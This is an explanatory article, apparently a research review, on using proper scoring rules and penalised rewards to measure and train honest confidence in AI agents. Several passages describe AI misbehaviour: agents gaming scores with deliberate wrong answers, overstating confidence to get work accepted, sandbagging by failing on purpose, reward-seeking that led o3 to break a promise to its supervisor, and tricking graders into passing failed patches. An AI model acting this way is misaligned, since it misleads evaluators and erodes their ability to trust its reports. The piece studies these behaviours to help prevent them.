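A scoring rule is "proper" if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The most common example is the Brier score, which squares the distance, so the loss is (q − y)². If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected loss is

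p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent's report affects only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p, so an honest report gives the smallest expected loss. An agent that believes its answer has a 30% chance of being correct and reports 30% loses 0.21 on average. If it reports 90% instead, it loses 0.57 on average, and the extra 0.36 is the square of the 0.6 difference between its report and its belief.

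The logarithmic score is also proper. It deducts −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the same agent loses 0.61 on average if it is honest and 1.64 if it reports 90%. It penalizes confident wrong answers much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence loses 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 100% confidence, the Brier loss is 1 and the logarithmic loss is infinite, so one such error makes the average loss infinite.

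A proper scoring rule amounts to an average over many penalty thresholds. It is as if a program used the stated probability to decide whether to submit the answer, first at a threshold of 1%, then at 2%, and so on up to 99%. An honest report leads to the best decision at every threshold. If the agent believes 30% but reports 90%, the program wrongly submits the answer at every threshold between the two. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0% and 100%. The agent does not have to apply a threshold itself, which many models do badly.

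### Why calibration is not enough

Many evaluators report a calibration error instead. They group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and average the gaps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a forecaster can get a perfect result by always stating the overall success rate, though this gives no information about which answers to trust.

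Suppose two agents each solve 40 tasks out of 100. The first states 40% confidence on every task. The second states 70% on 50 tasks, of which it solves 35, and 10% on the other 50, of which it solves 5. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only the second agent's stated confidence helps a user decide which work to check. The average loss under the Brier score is 0.24 for the first agent and 0.15 for the second.

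Calibration error and Brier score can rank models differently. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models on all 104 matches. Gemini had the lowest calibration error, at 0.068, but the worst Brier score, logarithmic score and accuracy. The differences in Brier score were small, and a bookmaker's odds did better than any of the models.

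An agent can also game the Brier score if it chooses both the answer and the probability. A correct answer given 100% confidence has a loss of zero, and so does a deliberately wrong answer given 0%. An agent that has a 50% chance of being right and reports it honestly has an expected loss of 0.25, so it would score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The calibration error in Humanity's Last Exam can be gamed in a similar way, although that benchmark also publishes accuracy, which would expose the tactic.

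### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

Evaluators can close this gap by giving a point for a correct answer and then subtracting the Brier loss. The combined score is y − (q − y)², and its expected value is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

An agent that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected score of p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.36, and one with a 20% chance has 0.04. Deliberate nonsense earns nothing. The agent does best by submitting its best answer with an honest probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* for a score they designed for training models.

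| Stated confidence | Score if correct | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

Stating 0% has the same effect as abstaining, and an agent that always states 100% faces an ordinary one-point penalty for each wrong answer. The score also rewards knowing which answers are right. An agent that solves half its tasks but can't tell which half earns 0.25 points per task by stating 50% each time. If it knew exactly which half, it could earn 0.5 points per task.

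The combined score also ranks agents identically to an average over thresholds. Suppose abstaining earns t points, as Kalai and colleagues propose, and a program uses the stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain at every threshold t from 0 to 1. The average result is then (1 + combined score) / 2.

The logarithmic loss cannot replace the Brier loss here. An agent that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so it would again do better to submit nonsense at 0% confidence. Only answers with at least a 65% chance of being right would be worth submitting. Damani and colleagues note that other proper scoring rules can work if their losses have an upper limit.

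### Certainty-based marking

Medical students in London have taken exams scored in much this way. Physiology departments there set up certainty-based marking in about 1994, according to *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College* (Gardner-Medwin and Curtin, 2006). After each answer, the student chooses one of three certainty levels, which determines the marks at stake. *Using certainty-based marking*, a teachers' guide from the online learning platform Moodle, gives the full scheme.

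| Certainty level | Mark if correct | Mark if wrong | Best choice if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 1 | 0 | Below 67% |
| 2 (middle) | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 (high) | 3 | −6 | Above 80% |
| No response | 0 | 0 | Never better than level 1 |

The thresholds follow from the expected marks, which are p at level 1, 4p − 2 at level 2 and 9p − 6 at level 3. A student who is 90% sure expects 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1 marks at the three levels, and should choose level 3. At 60%, the expected marks are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.6, so level 1 is best. The scheme is a proper scoring rule with only three possible reports. It doesn't reward nonsense, because a wrong answer never earns a mark. Moodle defines the levels by their marks because words such as "very sure" mean different things to different people.

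Experience with certainty-based marking mainly shows that it can be used in large exams. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) describes 17 exams for first- and second-year medical students at University College London, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. In *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, Gardner-Medwin describes students using the scheme for self-assessment and learning to judge their own confidence. He also argues that it makes tests easier to write, because examiners have less need for complex questions.

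### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions require exact calculation, a quarter require spatial reasoning, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100.

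The table shows some of the results. Its last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of correct answers minus the Brier loss.

| Test-taker | Brier loss | Correct | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.724 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.657 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.649 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.600 |
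| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.482 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.186 |
| Random guesses stated at 25% | 0.188 | 25.0% | 0.063 |

Random guessing that states its true 25% chance of being right beats Claude Opus 4.1 and four other models on Brier loss alone. The combined score ranks guessing last and separates Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from Claude Opus 4.6, which tie on Brier loss. The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, so it is a poor guide to how other people would do.

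Some models refused to answer, mostly to avoid reproducing text from copyrighted books. Under ffrench-Constant and colleagues' rule, a refusal is scored as a random answer with 25% confidence. They argue that leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. But their results table counts only responses that were not refusals, so it is unclear whether the published averages include these random answers.

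The substitution also rewards an overconfident model for refusing. If Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused every question, its Brier loss would roughly halve and its combined score would fall from 0.186 to about 0.063.

Models must give a probability without being told how it will be scored. ConfidenceBench therefore measures how well they state their confidence when nothing in the prompt rewards honesty. These results don't show whether models would do better if they knew the scoring rule.

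### Forecasting contests

Proper scoring is already normal in forecasting, where people and programs state probabilities for future events. Forecasters can't exploit the gap in the Brier score because the organiser chooses the event and they supply only the probability.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI bots with professional forecasters. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the best bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' forecasts into another. The bot team scored 1.25 points per question lower than the professional team, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 lower to 2.37 higher. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

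Metaculus bases its points on the logarithmic score. On a yes/no question, trailing by 20 points is like giving the actual outcome a 57% chance when the other team gave it 70%, and trailing by 1.25 points is like giving it 69%. The 1.25-point gap was not statistically significant.

In the spring, nine of the ten individual professionals still had a higher total score than every bot. Metaculus ranks participants by total instead of average score, which encourages them to answer more questions and makes it harder to place highly by getting lucky on a few.

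A fair comparison also needs human forecasts made under the same conditions as the AI forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a similar result on its own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because both teams forecast the same events in the same season.

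### How agents judge their finished work

AI agents are much worse at forecasting their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. For each repair, a second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the probability of success. In one condition it saw only the task, in another it reviewed the finished patch, and in a third the researchers told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

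| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After reviewing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Under certainty-based marking, if GPT-5.2-Codex had stated 73% confidence in every patch, it would have chosen level 2 each time and lost an average of 0.6 marks per task. It would have gained an average of 0.35 marks per task at level 1.

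The estimates were also poor predictors of which patches would fail. A standard measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. For reviews of finished patches, it was 58% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 51% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Claude Opus 4.5. It was 64% when Claude looked for bugs, but with only 100 tasks, the improvement could be chance.

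Kaddour and colleagues corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence with a simple statistical adjustment, which cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. A benchmark that published only the calibration error would then have made the agent look excellent. But the adjustment keeps the estimates in the same order, so a user would still have had little idea which patches to trust.

Agents that search the web seem to judge their answers better. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on hard research questions and had the agent report its confidence at every step. At the final step, successful runs had higher confidence than failed ones about 85% of the time. The agents were still overconfident. Their final confidence averaged 65%, but they succeeded about 31% of the time.

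The type of task doesn't fully explain the difference. Li and colleagues also tested three models on TerminalBench 2.0, where agents type commands to a computer, and the final figure was between 79% and 87%. Those agents reported on their own work and had seen the results of their commands, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers couldn't run anything. That may have affected the figures, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

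### When to ask

An estimate made before the work can help a user decide which tasks to give an agent. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After removing problems that were unclear or already solved, they compared its forecasts with its results on 87. It gave itself a 62% chance on average and resolved nine, or 10%. Its Brier loss was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have had by stating 50% every time.

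The forecasts were still useful for choosing among problems. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. *Blind Spots* (2026) also found that models were overconfident before starting work on two sets of terminal tasks. The gap between forecast and actual success ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model.

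Asking an agent for its confidence partway through a task could let a user stop a failing run early, but the answers are often unreliable. Halfway through Li and colleagues' research tasks, successful runs had higher stated confidence than failed ones at most 60% of the time. Agents often switched from one line of search to another, so their confidence at the halfway point was about an approach they might later abandon. On TerminalBench, where agents changed direction less often, the halfway figure was 66% to 78%.

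More information does not always make an agent's estimate more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that watched the work lowered its average estimate from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The estimate fell by 46 points on successful runs and 38 on failed ones, so a falling estimate did not indicate failure.

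When scoring a submission, it is best to ask for the agent's confidence after it has finished and before it gets any feedback, because the probability then refers to a fixed piece of work. An agent that forecasts earlier can still influence whether its forecast comes true. Under the Brier score, an agent that forecast 30% and then found the solution would lose 0.49 by submitting it but only 0.09 by failing on purpose. The combined score removes this incentive to fail, because success earns 2q points more than failure, where q is the earlier forecast. However, an agent that forecast 0% would score the same whether it succeeded or failed.

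An agent can also use its final confidence estimate to decide whether to try again, without learning anything about the hidden answer. Li and colleagues tested a method that restarts the task when final confidence is below 90%, for up to ten attempts in total. For a similar number of steps, it solved more tasks than a method that interrupted the agent whenever its confidence dropped mid-task.

### What an agent could gain by misreporting

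A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the reported confidence doesn't affect the agent's other goals. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that if estimates were well calibrated, developers could accept high-confidence work automatically and send the rest to human reviewers. An agent trying to get its work accepted would then have a reason to overstate its confidence.

Suppose the developer accepts any patch with a stated confidence of at least 80%, and the agent estimates that its patch has a 35% chance of being right. Reporting 80% lowers its expected score by 0.45², or about 0.2 points, under either the Brier score or the combined score. If acceptance is worth half a point to the agent, it gains by overstating its confidence. The developer could make the confidence score count three times as much, which would raise the expected loss to about 0.6 points. An agent that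 estimates 75% would still report 80%, but that does much less harm. The developer must also check enough of the accepted work to find out which reports were false.

Competition can have a similar effect. If only first place on a leaderboard matters, an agent that expects to finish second may do better by exaggerating every forecast. Exaggerating lowers its expected score but may raise its chance of an unusually high one.

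An agent may also try to look less capable than it is. If it failed on purpose and stated 0% confidence, it would get a perfect Brier score, as if it had judged its limits accurately. Its combined score would be zero, the same as for an agent that couldn't do the task, so neither score would reveal the deception. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent aiming for a particular low score has to predict accurately which tasks it can solve. An overconfident agent would fail more often than it intended, which might reveal that it was failing on purpose.

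The overconfidence in these studies may not be deliberate. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models' behaviour matches their stated confidence by offering them a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities of success they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts they then failed. This suggests that the stated probabilities reflected something the models used in deciding. On RiskEval's questions, however, GPT-5-mini usually acted against its stated confidence, so evaluators can't assume that a model's behaviour matches the confidence it states.

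An evaluator can also prevent the agent's stated confidence from affecting the rest of the run. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) asks for the probability in a separate question, and the answer doesn't affect when the agent stops, which tools it may use or what credit it gets. This removes the reward for exaggerating, but also any reward for accuracy. The method suits an evaluator who wants to measure an agent's confidence, but one who wants to make that confidence more accurate has to let the stated probability affect the agent's score.

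## Training models on rewards that penalise wrong answers

Developers can also use a scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning, where it changes the model itself. If two copies of a model train on the same questions with different rewards, and only one learns to guess, the reward caused the guessing. Comparing finished models can't establish whether the reward was the cause.

### How a reward makes guessing more common

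In the usual form of this training, a model attempts each question several times, and attempts that earn more than the group's average reward become more likely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how a behaviour spreads. In each round of training, the behaviour's weight grows in proportion to π × A, where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and A is its average advantage, or how far its reward exceeds the group's average. The report compares predictions based on this idea with the results of 318 training runs.

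Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. If right answers earn one point and everything else earns zero, the average reward is 0.25. The abstention is below that average and the seven answers, which average 0.29, are above it, so training makes abstention rarer. If each wrong answer loses a point, the average reward for all eight attempts falls to −0.375. The abstention still earns zero, which is now above the average, while the seven answers average −0.43, slightly below it, so training makes abstention more common.

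The formula also implies that training can't reinforce a behaviour the model never tries. If the model answers in all eight attempts, a penalty can make right answers more likely than wrong ones, but it can't teach the model to abstain.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with either a right-or-wrong reward or the combined score, which gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier loss. They trained one model with each reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the models often lacked the necessary evidence. A second pair trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The researchers then tested all the models on questions similar to their training questions and on other kinds.

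| Training questions and reward | Accuracy, familiar tests | Calibration error, familiar tests | Accuracy, unfamiliar tests | Calibration error, unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: combined | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
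| Mathematics: right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: combined | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy on familiar tests. The right-or-wrong reward made calibration on unfamiliar tests worse than it had been before training. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had a calibration error of 0.37, equal to the share of questions it got wrong. It would have had the same error if it had stated 100% confidence every time, and it did state at least 90% confidence for nearly all its answers.

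The models differed in more than their reward, because only those trained on the combined score practised stating their confidence. They were also prompted to analyse their uncertainty first. Damani and colleagues tested the effect of this analysis by adding it to the other HotpotQA model at test time, which lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model trained on the combined score raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09, so the analysis explains little of the difference. Training on the combined score also gave lower calibration error in OLMo 2 (0.09 against 0.38) and, by a smaller margin, in Qwen3-8B (0.23 against 0.36).

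Training can also teach a model to exploit flaws in a badly designed score. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct. A reward that combined correctness with the logarithmic score had the same result on a game of predicting random draws, where the model was usually unsure. On HotpotQA, however, a model trained with the same kind of reward still reached 59.5% accuracy, so a model does not always learn to produce nonsense when the reward favours it.

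### Training with different penalties

Damani and colleagues' main models all had to answer every question, so their results concern stated confidence rather than guessing. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested guessing more directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. Every prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know". Each copy had a different penalty for wrong answers, from 0 to 20 points, but the copy with no penalty also needed slightly different training settings to keep its answers in the required format.

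The copy trained with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The copies trained with penalties of 1, 2 or 5 got less than 2% wrong. They abstained on roughly 5% to 15% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so they had learned which puzzles to avoid. Their caution also reduced the share of puzzles solved, from 84% with no penalty to 77.5% with a one-point penalty.

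Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult school mathematics. A one-point penalty cut errors from 11.4% to 6.25%, while correct answers fell by only about one percentage point. A ten-point penalty cut errors to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems. If a wrong answer loses ten points, that model scores about 35 points per hundred problems, compared with 25 for the model trained with a one-point penalty and −25 for the one trained with no penalty.

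These experiments are good evidence that a right-or-wrong reward causes guessing, at least in small models, because the same starting model learned to guess or to abstain depending on the penalty for a wrong answer.

A high penalty can also make training fail. With L = 20, the puzzle-solving model learned to abstain on everything. The copy with L = 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles after about 80 training steps, but on only 10% by step 300. This is probably because a model makes many errors early in training, so abstaining earns more than answering. If it then stops answering altogether, every attempt earns zero and training has no successful answers to reinforce. The model with L = 10 presumably still answered often enough for training to reinforce answering once it earned more than abstaining.

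### Trained abstention compared with a filter

A developer can avoid this risk by leaving the model unchanged and filtering its answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B and short trivia questions. At a confidence threshold of t, a correct answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong answer lost t and an abstention earned 0. At t = 85%, for example, a correct answer earned 0.15 points and a wrong answer lost 0.85. This is the usual penalty on a different scale, so the model should still answer only when its confidence exceeds t.

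They tried four variants of reinforcement learning, each with three random seeds, at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. The variants differed in how many attempts training compared at once, whether each question appeared at one threshold or all three, and whether the reward followed the stated threshold. For comparison, they put a calibrated filter like Moon's after the original model. In another method, they used 8,000 labelled examples to train a separate copy of the model, called a selector, to judge answers.

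The tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the models had not seen in training. The table gives points per hundred questions, averaged over the two thresholds. TriviaQA was also the source of the training questions, while NQ-Open was used only for testing.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: points | NQ-Open: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
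| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | −2.3 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious, but on TriviaQA no variant scored as well as the simple filter. The selector did best on both datasets, although on NQ-Open every method scored below abstaining on every question. The selector learned from answers to 2,000 questions, while each reinforcement-learning run used only 504, so these results do not show that filters are better in general.

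Some of the NQ-Open losses were grading errors. The grader accepted only answers that matched a listed phrase after minor clean-up. When a person reviewed 150 responses with ChatGPT's help, 40 of the 62 that the grader had marked wrong were correct. The sample was not random, so the overall error rate is unknown. The same kind of matching also decided the training rewards, and a model penalised for correct answers will learn to withhold them.

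In earlier runs, Terven and colleagues also compared the penalised reward with a right-or-wrong one, using three models and two datasets. The penalised reward led to a higher test score in all six combinations, by 13 to 45 points per hundred questions. The test also penalised errors, so the higher scores show that training under a suitable rule helps, but not that the models learned more facts.

### Thresholds the model hasn't seen

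With most of these rewards, models learned a fixed level of caution. An evaluator who wants to change the penalty needs a model that can adjust its caution to match, and training has been much less successful at producing such models.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on mathematics problems whose prompts stated penalties from 0 to 10. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with a difference of 34 points between separately trained models. Training with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of those used, worked slightly better than varying the penalty. The researchers suggest that the changes in penalty acted partly as noise during training.

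Terven and colleagues' models also barely responded to the stated threshold. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by 2.0 points in the variant whose reward followed the threshold, and by 2.2 points in the otherwise identical variant whose reward ignored it. One difficulty is that training compares attempts at the same question. If every attempt gives an answer, raising the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison between attempts doesn't change.

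Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with examples to imitate instead of rewards. In the examples, the model answered when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold and abstained otherwise. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75%, it answered 1%. Adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words", which is unrelated to confidence, before the question raised that share to at least 93%.

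When trained at four thresholds instead of two, the model answered 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It beat constant abstention at two thresholds it hadn't seen, 40% and 60%, but not at 75%. The extra line still removed nearly all its caution. Qwen2.5-7B beat constant abstention at 75% after training at only two thresholds, though Moon ran this test with only one seed.

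### A habit of guessing or an effort to please the grader

Models can learn to guess for different reasons. One may have a habit of answering, while another may consider what its grader rewards and act accordingly. Both guess under a right-or-wrong reward, so they can't be told apart by their scores.

The behaviour Moon found looks like a habit, since an irrelevant change in wording undid it. Damani and colleagues found a clearer example of habit in a version of their mathematics model that was given some example analyses before reinforcement learning. All its training problems had numerical answers. On questions from other subjects, it often worked out the right answer and then submitted an apparently random number, which no reasonable grading scheme would reward. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised its accuracy on unfamiliar tests from 43.8% to 49.8%.

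In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found signs of the other explanation in a much larger model. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how an AI system behaves, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

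Each copy then faced a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The information about the grader therefore affected the model's behaviour much more after further training.

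Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the late version had just become more responsive to anything it read. They assigned opposing preferences about harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, to graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed little. This suggests that training had increased the grader's influence in particular.

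The experiment is limited evidence about guessing because none of the documents concerned wrong-answer penalties or abstention, and the released o3 also had safety training. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may pursue reward on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The same model could therefore guess out of habit on trivia questions and guess to get a higher score from the grader when repairing software.

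### What happens when a benchmark changes its rule

Suppose a software benchmark starts deducting a point for every broken patch. An agent that guesses out of habit will keep submitting doubtful patches, and its score will be lower until its developer retrains it. An agent that tries to please the grader may change as soon as it learns of the new rule. Its score will improve, but it may go back to submitting doubtful patches when it works for a company if it thinks only passing the tests matters there.

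The evaluator would be wrong to treat the second agent's improvement as general caution. Running the same tasks with a stated penalty and with no stated rule would help, but may not be conclusive. When Højmark and colleagues described a conflict between grader and user in a prompt, GPT-5.5 recognised it as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. They trained models on invented documents partly to avoid this problem. Outside evaluators usually can't retrain a company's model, so they have to rely on prompts, which are the weaker method.

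Developers could try to train a model that adapts to any penalty by using many different scoring rules, but this might also make the model more likely to seek reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

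If 100 kinds of task get equal training time, a habit that helps on only one of them gets reinforced in 1% of the training, while a strategy of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced in all of it. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post based on a toy model, reaches a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, if the training is diverse enough.

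If this holds for scoring rules, a model trained under many penalties might follow a stated penalty better and also attend more to its grader when no penalty is stated. Neither work tested this. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on one kind of problem with only five penalties, so its weak response is little evidence of what training on thousands of different tasks would do.

### Longer tasks

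The experiments that penalised errors during training all used short questions or puzzles, which the model answered once, without tools. Højmark and colleagues tested agents on coding tasks, but they studied the effects of an existing training run and did not add a penalty for wrong submissions. These studies therefore give good evidence that changing the reward can reduce guessing on short questions, but they did not test whether it would do the same for an agent that works for hours.

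Long tasks make the problem harder. An agent can avoid a penalty by testing its work more thoroughly or by giving up. Giving up takes a single step, while thorough testing may take hundreds, so the agent will probably learn to give up first. A developer might reduce the risk by starting with a small penalty and raising it once the agent solves a fair share of its tasks.

Training on long tasks also takes far more agent time. Each of Terven and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs needed 12,096 responses, none longer than 32 tokens. If each response were an hour-long software repair, one run would take 504 days of agent time, although a developer could run many repairs in parallel.

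A penalty also increases what an agent can gain by deceiving the grader. With no penalty, tricking the grader into passing a failed patch gains the agent 1 point. With a penalty of L = 3, it gains 4, because the agent also avoids losing 3. The agent could avoid that loss honestly by abstaining, but only if it has learned to consider abstaining.
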